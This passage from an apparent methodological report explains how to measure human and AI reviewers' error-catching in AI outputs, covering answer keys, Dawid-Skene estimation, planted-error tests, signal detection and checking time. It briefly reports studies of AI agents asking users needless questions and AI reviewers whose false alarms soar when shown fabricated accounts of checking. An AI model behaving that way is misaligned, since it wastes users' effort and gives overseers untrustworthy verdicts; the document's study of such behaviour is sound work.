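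Total disagreement was 8.55% in the first review and 10.69% in the second, and human mistakes accounted for about 38% and 11% of it. Using the human extraction as the answer key would have counted all of the disagreements as model errors. The model's most common mistake was reporting "not specified" when the paper did contain the information. This comparison doesn't detect mistakes that the model and the human had in common.

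In *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models assess their own limits, the author labelled 420 items with the automated scores hidden, then reviewed the 42 disagreements. Forty came from parsing errors, in which software failed to extract a model's response properly. One came from an ambiguous item, and only one (0.24% of the 420 items) was a genuine labelling error.

Whether 0.24% is the right error rate depends on what the labels are for. A score based on a misread response is still wrong, and including the parsing errors raises the rate to nearly 10%. Of the 40 parsing errors, 35 came from a single experiment, so one software fix might prevent most of them. That experiment also supplied 220 of the 420 items, so the overall rate is a poor guide to error rates in the others. The one genuine error was among 50 items from a different experiment, a rate of 2%, but a single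 error is very weak evidence for any rate.

Human slips can look like differences of judgement. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that ask users needless questions. A fixed rule decided when a supervisor should have stepped in, and an independent annotator judged 60 episodes without seeing the rule's verdicts. In three episodes, the annotator turned out to have pressed "n" when they meant "y". Correcting these raised agreement (kappa) from 0.791 to 0.921, which is consistent with a drop from five disagreements to two.

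The researchers report both values, as anyone making such corrections should. When a team looks for slips only among disagreements, its corrections can only raise agreement, because a slip that matches the other verdict goes unnoticed. An answer key is also much less useful if the people being compared with it could see it. Zavattari and colleagues disclose that in another round the episode names, which contained a code for the right answer, were visible to the first author, who reports not noticing them.

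### Estimating error profiles from the verdicts alone

With enough reviewers it is possible to estimate everyone's error profile without any key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, where several doctors may take the same history and nobody knows the patient's true response. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for viewers' engagement, sets out the procedure in four steps:

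1. Use the reviewers' labels to estimate the most likely answer to each item. A majority vote will do as a start.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each reviewer's error rates.
3. Re-estimate the answers, giving each reviewer's verdict the weight that those error rates justify.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose three reviewers check the same 1,000 AI outputs, of which 150 are wrong. A catches 90% of the errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. B and C each catch 80%, but they also flag 20% of the correct outputs. An analyst knows none of this and sees only who flagged what. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the counts should look roughly like this:

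| Who flagged the output | Outputs | Chance it is wrong: majority vote | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 87 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| A and one other | 48 | 100% | 88% | 89% |
| B and C only | 43 | 100% | 59% | 22% |
| A only | 16 | 0% | 18% | 33% |
| B only or C only | 272 | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Nobody | 534 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The majority vote marks 178 outputs as wrong. A flagged 135 of them, an apparent catch rate of 76%, while B and C each flagged 154, or 87%. A looks like the worst of the three at catching errors because when B and C both flag a correct output and A doesn't, that output is counted as an error A missed. The apparent false-alarm rates are 2% for A and about 17% each for B and C.

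Now take an output that only B and C flagged. The analyst compares two explanations, multiplying the probability of each by the chance that the reviewers would then have given these verdicts:

output is wrong: q(1 − sA) × sB × sC = 0.178 × 0.242 × 0.865 × 0.865 ≈ 0.032

output is correct: (1 − q)(1 − fA) × fB × fC = 0.822 × 0.981 × 0.165 × 0.165 ≈ 0.022

The chance that it is wrong is therefore 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.022), or 59%. In the next round, the analyst recalculates the error rates, counting each of these 43 outputs as 59% of a wrong output and 41% of a correct one. The new rates lower the chance to 49%, and further rounds lower it to 22%. By then the estimates have settled at the true values, with A's catch rate at 90% and the others' at 80%. A flag from A alone is now stronger evidence of an error than flags from both B and C.

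Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a reviewer whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has no effect on this calculation, while a biased reviewer can still be informative. Someone who is always wrong would be as useful as someone who is always right, provided that most of the others are reliable. If too many are unreliable, the method can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because swapping "wrong" and "correct" throughout would fit the data equally well.

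They applied the method to crowd workers' judgements of which sense a word has in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per item. The model assigned high certainty to most answers, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the process cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. However, that certainty is reliable only if the model's assumptions hold, including the assumption that each item has a single true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the method on safety ratings and found that it treats legitimate minority opinions as incompetence.

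When the assumptions do hold, the gain over voting can be large. In a simulation with three annotators per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. The annotators' error rates in that test differed between the two classes, which majority voting ignores. But unless a programmer builds it in, simulated annotators do not share a draft or a misconception, as real reviewers may.

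### When every reviewer has seen the same draft

The method assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that under this assumption, a reviewer's response depends on the item only through its true label. If an output is wrong, knowing that reviewer A missed the error should not change our estimate of whether reviewer B missed it.

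Difficult items violate this assumption even without AI. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives a medical example, in which several tests may all work less well on mild cases of a disease. Passonneau and Carpenter describe annotators who missed the same hard-to-identify names.

Reviewers can also make the same errors because they check the same AI draft. If it contains a plausible wrong figure, anchoring, the pull of an answer already seen, draws them all toward accepting it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and 60 of those errors are plausible enough that reviewers flag them only 1% of the time, the same rate as correct outputs. Each reviewer catches 90% of the other 40. The true AI error rate is 10% and the true catch rate is about 37%. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate an AI error rate of 4% and a catch rate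 of 90%, because nothing in the verdicts distinguishes the 60 plausible errors from correct outputs. Having more reviewers check the same drafts would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

The data also may not show when the assumptions are wrong. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which give seven independent proportions. The method has seven unknowns: the AI error rate, three catch rates and three false-alarm rates. It can therefore usually fit the data perfectly, which leaves no way to test the assumptions. With two reviewers there are five unknowns and only three independent proportions, so the method needs a third reviewer or outside information. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives exact formulas for the three-test case and says that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

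Repeated approval is misleading for the same reason. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct outputs, and the model is wrong 10% of the time. One approval raises the chance that an output is correct from 90% to 96.7%, and three independent approvals raise it to 99.7%. If all three reviewers make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 96.7% after the first approval. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that when a bias persists, treating each judgement as independent can make confidence in a wrong label grow without limit. Their method allows for two explanations of the judgements, that the label is right or that a shared bias favours it, and can request a new label instead of another inspection. Compared with tracking the two possibilities separately, this reduced their measure of expected loss by 4.65% on average where shared bias made repeated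 inspections unreliable. The method assumes that its user already knows how strong the bias is.

The most dependable remedy is to check some outputs properly. In work summarised by the US National Institutes of Health, the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed in 2004 that error rates estimated without a gold standard depend on how one assumes the tests are related, and that one can rarely tell from the data which assumption is right. In a follow-up paper, they found that having the gold standard for even a small percentage of cases largely removes the problem. In the example above, experts who worked through 200 random outputs without seeing the drafts would find about 20 errors, where the method predicts 8.

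Another option is to recruit reviewers who have less in common. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows errors to be related within a group of labellers, as long as there are at least three groups and errors are unrelated between them. By that logic, everyone who saw the AI draft belongs to one group, however many there are.

These problems are not a reason to use a single reviewer as the answer key instead. The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the gold standard.

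### Separating the reviewer from the item

Reviewers often check different material, so their raw catch rates aren't comparable. Someone who catches 60% of the errors in messy handwritten invoices may be better than someone who catches 80% in clean printed ones. When the true answers are known, a *mixed-effects model* can separate the two influences:

log-odds that reviewer i catches error j = m + a_i − d_j

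Here m is the overall level, a_i is how much better than average reviewer i is, and d_j is how much harder than average error j is. The model is "mixed" because m is a fixed number, while the a's and d's are treated as draws from two bell curves whose widths the analyst estimates.

The standard deviations of reviewer skill and error difficulty show which contributes more to differences in catch rates. Suppose an average reviewer has a 70% chance of catching an average error, and the standard deviations, in log-odds, are 0.5 for reviewers and 1.5 for errors. A reviewer one standard deviation above average then catches an average error 79% of the time, and a reviewer one standard deviation below catches it 59% of the time. An average reviewer catches an error one standard deviation easier than average 91% of the time, but an error one standard deviation harder only 34% of the time. In that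 case, finding out what makes the hard errors hard would help more than replacing the weaker reviewers.

The model also adjusts for small samples. A reviewer who has caught 10 out of 10 errors of average difficulty gets an estimated catch rate of about 80%, not 100%, because a perfect score on so few errors could easily be luck. But the model can separate skill from difficulty only if reviewers check some of the same items or if items are assigned at random. If only the best reviewer ever sees the hardest invoices, an analyst can't tell from the data whether skill or difficulty explains the result. An analyst can also let a reviewer's skill vary by type of error, which would distinguish A's trouble with blanks from B's trouble with tax.

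Similar models exist for projects without an answer key. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)). The analyst estimates the reviewers' abilities, the easiness of each item and the true labels together. Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* mentions another approach, which adds normally distributed effects to a Dawid and Skene-type model. These models handle ordinary difficulty better, but they still can't detect an error that every reviewer accepts as readily as a correct output.

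### Whether expertise or past accuracy predicts a reviewer's errors

Experience seems to matter less than one would expect, at least for extracting data. Mathes and colleagues summarise a 2010 study by Horton and others that compared 87 people with minimal, moderate or substantial experience. However the researchers defined experience, the median error rate in every group was between 24% and 28%. The groups also differed little in how much they left out or got wrong, though the least experienced generally took longer. In a 2009 study by Tendal and others, experienced methodologists agreed with one another on 61% of trials and PhD students on 46%. That study had no reference standard, so it doesn't show that the methodologists were right more often.

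Individuals can differ widely even within one profession. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how well 140 radiologists detected 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Without AI, the share of real findings that a radiologist detected ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%. Luck probably contributed to those extremes, since each person read only 60 cases, but the middle half of the group still spanned 15.3 percentage points. These figures are for reading X-rays unaided, not for checking an AI's output.

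In the same study, the effect of seeing the AI's predictions varied between radiologists, from a 1.4-point reduction in average error to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point scale. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict who would improve.

More recent reviews give more support to the idea that novices gain most from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reports that trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists generally improved more than experienced radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) found the same in several papers, but notes that many of the experience groups contained a single reader. These findings may be compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who studied only radiologists, because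 a trainee differs more from a specialist than one radiologist does from another. Gaining more from AI also doesn't mean checking it well, since a novice who accepts every suggestion will improve a lot if the AI is usually right but will catch none of its errors.

Regression to the mean makes past accuracy hard to use. If 20 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 70% and each is tested on 20 errors, the best will typically score about 90% and the worst about 50% by luck alone. If a manager then sends the low scorers on a course and retests them, they will average about 70%, even if the course taught them nothing.

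Yu and colleagues show how easily this can produce a false finding. When they measured radiologists' unaided error and their improvement with AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit significantly more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each measurement. A company can take the same precaution by choosing reviewers on one half of its test items and estimating their error rates on the other.

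## How do planted errors show what a reviewer catches?

Test items with known answers take work to prepare, and a company that already logs every override may wonder whether it needs them. The log can't replace them, because the override rate, qs + (1 − q)f, depends on three unknowns. Every row of this table gives an override rate of 5%:

| AI error rate (q) | Catch rate (s) | False-alarm rate (f) | Remaining error rate |
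|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.25% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 5% |

The reviewer in the top row is perfect. The one in the middle row misses four out of five errors, and the one in the bottom row raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. Knowing q would help a little. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer who overrides 5% of its outputs could be catching anywhere from none to a quarter of the errors.

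How much people edit is just as ambiguous. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft visit notes, the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physician who changed the least may have had excellent drafts or may have barely read them. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that residents at NYU Langone Health edited AI-written hospital summaries less than physician-written ones. Anyone judging by the edits alone would have thought the AI's drafts were better, yet the attending physicians who reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in them. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use such tools, argues that published studies have measured time and workload, not whether clinicians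 catch the errors.

Waiting for the AI to make its own mistakes can be slow. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it from their notes, which is a catch rate of 83% for a single mistake (95% confidence interval from about 36% to nearly 100%). A tester can instead use *planted errors*, which are mistakes put into the material on purpose. The tester then knows the right answer and decides how many errors there are.

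### Building the test

To test the invoice reviewers, a tester would take entries with confirmed correct values, alter some, and mix them with the untouched ones. The reviewers would then check the batch as usual. The catch rate is the share of altered entries they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untouched entries they flag.

The result depends largely on which errors are planted. A test that uses only swapped digits measures only how well reviewers catch swapped digits, so the planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, in roughly the same proportions. They should include omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that these may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. The tester also has to avoid leaving clues. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model check AI-written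 financial briefs that contained planted wrong figures. When the planted figure belonged to another company in the same brief, so that one number appeared twice, the AI reviewer caught it 89% of the time. It caught other kinds of error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period, between 44% and 67% of the time.

Each planted error must also be a real error that reviewers could find using the material they are given. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a test of AI reviewers, a radiology resident inserted errors into 100 reports. Board-certified radiologists then decided by consensus which errors to keep, leaving 397.

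The untouched items need the same care, because if one contains a mistake that nobody noticed, the tester will record a false alarm against any reviewer who finds it. Whether a long draft counts as clean may also depend on how strict the standard is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the share of real clinical notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the standard.

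The best comparison for a planted error is the same item without it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 tasks for *Beyond Accuracy* in which an AI assistant recommends, for example, a restaurant that must meet three requirements. In one version of each task the recommendation was correct, and in the other it broke one requirement. Their reviewers were AI models, which could judge both versions independently. A person would remember the first version, so half of the human reviewers should see one version and half the other.

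A test usually needs far more correct items than planted errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors and raises one false alarm on 100 correct items. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from almost zero to 5.4%, so the AI error rate at which review breaks even could be anything up to 7%. With 10 false alarms on 1,000 correct items, that range narrows to between about 0.7% and 2.5%. Measuring the 70% catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 planted errors, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 320.

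Reviewers shouldn't know that errors have been planted, because they may then look harder than usual. They also shouldn't be able to recognise a planted error by its format or position. The share of items that contain errors can also affect how many reviewers catch. If the errors are planted in real work, someone has to restore the right values before anybody uses the data.

Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as a catch. A reviewer might reject a wrong total for a bad reason, or reject it without correcting it. Chen and colleagues recorded whether the AI reviewer named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, which it did in 98% of catches. Lijo counted a planted error as caught only if the reviewer restored the true figure. Lijo's rule therefore measures sr instead of s in the remaining-error formula.

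### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer's catch rate can rise because they are better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or because they are rejecting more outputs of both kinds. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, treating an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal.

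The theory supposes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some correct entries look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the standard version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let d' (pronounced "d prime") be the distance between the centres of the curves, and put zero halfway between them. Correct outputs are then centred on −d'/2 and wrong ones on d'/2. The reviewer rejects an output whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, c. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

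s = Φ(d'/2 − c)

f = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting or adding them gives:

d' = z(s) − z(f)

c = −(z(s) + z(f)) / 2

The distance d' is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold c is the *criterion*. A positive c means the reviewer needs fairly strong evidence before rejecting an output, and a negative c means a slight suspicion is enough.

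The invoice reviewer with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a d' of 0.52 + 2.33 = 2.85 and a c of 0.90. Suppose the reviewer takes a course, and their catch rate rises to 80% and their false-alarm rate to 2.2%. Their d' is still about 2.85, so the course has made them more suspicious but no better at recognising errors. With an AI error rate of 10%, 40 errors per 1,000 entries would remain after their review, compared with 39 before the course. If their false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, their d' would have risen to 3.17 and 29 errors would have remained.

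Reviewers with a low d' therefore need training, clearer definitions or better access to the source document, while those with a badly placed criterion (c) need different instructions or incentives. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, which would raise c. Punishing reviewers for missed errors would presumably lower c and lead to more false alarms.

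The best place for the criterion depends on the AI error rate and on the harm that each kind of mistake does. If a missed error costs M and a spoiled correct output costs F, the total cost is lowest when:

c = ln[(1 − q)F / (qM)] / d'

The best criterion is the point at which one more rejection would do as much harm as good. If missing an error and rejecting a correct field are equally harmful, and the model gets 10% of fields wrong (q = 10%), the best criterion for the invoice reviewer is 0.77, not far from the actual 0.90. For the more accurate model, which gets 1% of fields wrong, it is 1.61. With that criterion, the reviewer would catch only 43% of errors but would spoil very few correct fields, reducing the errors per 1,000 fields from 10 to about 7. With a criterion of 0.90, the same reviewer raised them to about 13. Reviewing an accurate model can therefore still be worthwhile if the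 reviewer intervenes only when the evidence is strong.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how far an AI reviewer's criterion for flagging errors can move. They accompanied the assistant's recommendations with increasingly detailed accounts of how it had supposedly checked them. The AI reviewers caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail, but the most susceptible reviewer's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. That reviewer would have scored nearly full marks on a test with only wrong recommendations, because such a test can't measure false alarms.

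The theory treats all evidence as a single quantity, which doesn't always fit reviewers' mistakes. Reviewer B in the earlier comparison caught 97% of errors but spoiled 4% of correct entries. Most of B's mistakes came from the tax misreading, and B was probably confident about those entries, so advice to reject less readily would do little. Yet B's d' of 3.63 and c just below zero suggest a reviewer with excellent judgement who needs that advice. Unfairness can also be hard to plant. Gaube and colleagues note that group fairness may have to be monitored across many decisions, and a tester can't plant a pattern in a single output.

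Perfect scores also cause trouble, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction adds half a catch and one extra item:

s = (errors caught + 0.5) / (planted errors + 1)

The correction treats false alarms in the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in measuring how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors and raises no false alarms on 80 correct items has a d' of 4.5. A perfect score on a test ten times as long gives 6.0, so a very high d' may reflect the length of the test more than the reviewer's ability.

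### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

*EduPanel* planted errors in the work of an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, changing at most three per video. In the instructions, they warned that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors. They discarded 8 of the 34 altered scores as invalid, for instance because the experts had no clear consensus, and compared the remaining 26 with 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the reference standard.

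Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. Therefore:

d' = −0.15 + 1.28 ≈ 1.1

c = (0.15 + 1.28) / 2 ≈ 0.7

The criterion, c, suggests that the experts were reluctant to object, but it partly reflects the researchers' scoring rule. If a neutral rating of 3 had also counted as a catch, both rates would have been higher and c lower. The AUROC, which uses the whole agreement scale instead of a cut-off, was 0.77. For two bell curves of equal width, AUROC is Φ(d'/√2), so 0.77 corresponds to a d' of about 1.0. That is close to the d' calculated from the two rates, which is some evidence that the cut-off didn't distort the estimate of sensitivity much.

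Experts caught larger errors more often. If one uses the same 10% false-alarm rate throughout, sensitivity roughly doubles between the smallest errors and the largest:

| Distance of the planted score from the AI's original | Catch rate | d' |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

The overall 44% is thus an average over the errors the researchers happened to plant. If 70% of an AI's real errors were two points off, 20% three points and 10% four points, these experts would catch about 34% of them.

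The figures are also less precise than they may seem. The 44% rests on 12 experts × 26 errors = 312 verdicts, and treating these as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 50%. But some errors are harder than others for everyone, and some experts are better than others at finding all of them. With R reviewers and E errors, an approximate variance that allows for both is:

variance of the catch rate = s(1 − s) / (RE) × [1 + (R − 1)a + (E − 1)b]

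Here a is the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on the same error, and b is the correlation between one reviewer's verdicts on two errors. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.05, the interval would widen to about 32% to 56%. Once many people have judged the same few errors, adding more people barely narrows the interval.

*EduPanel* reports an interval of 0.74 to 0.80 for its AUROC, calculated by repeatedly resampling the videos. This accounts for variation between videos but not between experts, because every resample uses the same 12 experts. Resampling also tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. Lijo simulated a study of time savings with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each. The 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time when calculated by resampling tasks and 91% when calculated by resampling workers. Leaving out one worker at a time, with a correction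 for the small number of workers, raised this to 95%.

The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. *EduPanel* concludes that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating. But someone who has already scored a video independently will often be right to keep that score when the AI's is wrong, so the low revision rate doesn't show that the experts failed to act. A low rate would be a bad sign in a workflow where the AI's score stands unless the reviewer replaces it, and a test of that workflow would have to count replacements instead of expressions of doubt. Scoring the videos first probably also made it easier for the experts to notice the AI's errors.

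### Planted errors in medicine

Medical experiments with planted errors have produced very different catch rates, even within radiology. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and others, who put common mistakes such as missing words, spelling errors and confusion of left and right into radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the mistakes, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%.

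In an experiment by Dratsch and others, 27 radiologists read mammograms along with an AI's suggested rating of how suspicious each one looked. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The figures for wrong suggestions correspond to sr, because a reader who rejected the suggestion still had to find the right rating.

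The gap between about 85% and 20% is probably due more to the task than to the people. A misspelling is visible in the report itself, and a "left" that contradicts another sentence is almost as easy to see. To reject a wrong rating, a reader has to interpret the image and then trust that interpretation over the AI's. A hospital would therefore learn little from a proofreading test about how well its radiologists check AI suggestions.

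Some trials compare two groups instead of counting the errors reviewers catch. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. This comparison measures the overall harm from bad advice, including harm from errors that a physician noticed but couldn't correct. It doesn't give a catch rate, and its averages include physicians who never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

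### Are planted errors easier to find than natural ones?

If people find planted errors more easily than an AI's own mistakes, tests that use planted errors will overstate the catch rate. Lijo raises this as a limitation and cites *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which tested five AI models as code reviewers. The best model had an F1 score of 0.847 on 100 short pieces of code with planted bugs, but only 0.066 on 50 real changes from public software projects.

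The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of natural bugs, because the samples also differed in length and in how their answer keys were made. No planted-bug sample was longer than 40 lines, while 48 of the 50 real changes had at least 50. For the real changes, software had marked every line that the eventual fix altered, including reformatting and other unrelated edits. On a separate benchmark of 50 real code changes with an answer key prepared by people, the same model scored 0.364. That is still far below 0.847, but it suggests that much of the drop came from something other than the naturalness of the bugs.

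*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* makes a closer comparison, again with an AI reviewer. The same model scored 0.939 on wrong statements that the researchers constructed and 0.827 on ones that physicians curated. Neither study shows how large the gap is for human reviewers.

There is good reason to expect reviewers to catch planted and natural errors at different rates, because testers discard planted errors they can't show to be wrong. *EduPanel* left out any that required knowledge from outside the video. Yet one of the videos placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The screening rule keeps this kind of mistake out of the planted set. *EduPanel* also left out six unaltered AI scores that were more than a point away from the reference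 standard. The experts' reactions to these natural errors would have made a useful, though very small, comparison.

One remedy is to plant real mistakes. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, gathered 4,480 radiology reports with records of later corrections, and used the errors in them to test AI reviewers. A company could do the same with its own correction history, putting old mistakes back into new batches. These errors are realistic, but the history leaves out any that no reviewer caught. To avoid that bias, the company could run the AI on documents whose correct values are already known and plant the entries it gets wrong, though it would have to prepare those documents first.

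Testers can also match planted errors to natural ones in type, size and the length of the surrounding material, or reweight the results afterwards, as in the calculation that turned 44% into 34%. Matching corrects only for differences the tester has thought of. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results for planted and real errors separately, which at least lets readers see the difference.

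Planted errors are more reliable for comparing reviewers or screen layouts than for estimating the catch rate. If people catch 60% of a set of planted errors with one layout and 75% of the same set with another, the second layout will probably help them catch more natural errors too, unless it highlights the kind of mistake that the tester planted.

The most direct way to test whether planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones is to have experts establish the right answers for a sample of ordinary outputs, then count how many of the natural errors reviewers caught. When the model is accurate, experts have to check many outputs to find enough errors. Lijo planned such a comparison, but the AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them. At an AI error rate of 1%, experts would have to check about 2,000 outputs to find 20 natural errors. If a reviewer who catches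 70% of planted errors caught 10 of those 20, the confidence interval for natural errors would run from 27% to 73%. Because that range includes 70%, the result would not establish that the planted errors were easier to catch.

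## How much does more checking time improve error detection?

A catch rate from a planted-error test applies only to the pace the reviewers worked at. Someone who catches 40% of errors at one minute per item might catch 80% at ten minutes. To decide how long a check should take, a company needs to know how much the catch rate rises with more time per item, and whether reviewers would find more errors by spending the extra minutes elsewhere.

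### A formula from search theory

In *Search and Screening*, a 1946 report for the US Navy, the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out the chance of finding a target by looking steadily without knowing where it is. Lijo applies the result to people who check AI drafts:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the number of minutes spent checking, and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present. (This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa.) The formula assumes that a reviewer who hasn't yet found the error always has the same chance of finding it in the next minute. Each extra minute therefore catches the same fraction of the remaining errors, so it catches fewer errors than the minute before.

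If κ is 5 minutes, the catch rate is 33% after 2 minutes, 63% after 5 and 86% after 10. Out of 100 errors, the checker catches 63 in the first five minutes, 23 in the next five, and only 9 in the five after that.

### Spreading a fixed budget

Suppose a reviewer has 100 minutes for 100 items, all equally likely to be wrong. One minute on each item catches 18% of the errors. Five minutes on each of 20 items catches 63% of the errors in those items, but they contain only a fifth of all the errors, so the reviewer catches 13% of the total. Spreading the time works better because the first minute on any item is the most productive.

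That changes if opening an item takes time. If it takes half a minute to bring up the right document and find the right page, one minute per item leaves half a minute for searching, and the reviewer catches 9.5% of the errors. Spending five minutes on each of 20 items catches 12%. The best plan is to spend about 2.6 minutes on each of 39 items, which catches 13%. Even then, the reviewer catches over a quarter fewer errors than they could have without the half-minute delay, so a screen that opens each invoice at the right line may help more than a longer shift.

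People who supervise AI agents face a similar choice between a few long checks and many short ones. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming an agent's work once at the end with confirming it along the way, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each intermediate check took 38% less time, because users had to think about only the latest steps, and checking along the way shortened the whole task by 13.5%, or 36 seconds. Nearly all of the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

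### How long a reviewer should check

Lijo uses the formula to work out the best checking time. Suppose a missed error causes M minutes of work later on, repairing a caught error takes R minutes, and the reviewer wants to minimise the total. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, the chance that the item still contains an undiscovered error is q·e^(−V/κ), and the chance of finding that error in the next minute is roughly 1/κ. The reviewer should therefore stop when:

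q·e^(−V/κ) = κ / (M − R)

If the right-hand side is called q*, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/q*), or zero if q is already below q*. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and M = 600, so a missed error costs ten hours and q* is about 0.85%. The formula then gives:

| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
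| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As long as the AI error rate is above q*, a better AI makes review faster but doesn't reduce the risk of error that remains afterward, because the reviewer starts with fewer errors and stops sooner. A low catch rate doesn't prove carelessness, since the catch rate falls from 92% to 15% as the AI error rate goes from 10% to 1%, even though this reviewer uses time optimally at both rates.

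A company can reduce the share of errors that escape (q*) by making errors easier to find. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5 at an AI error rate of 10%, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 and q* halves. Raising the reviewer's penalty for a missed error also lowers q*, but it lengthens the check.

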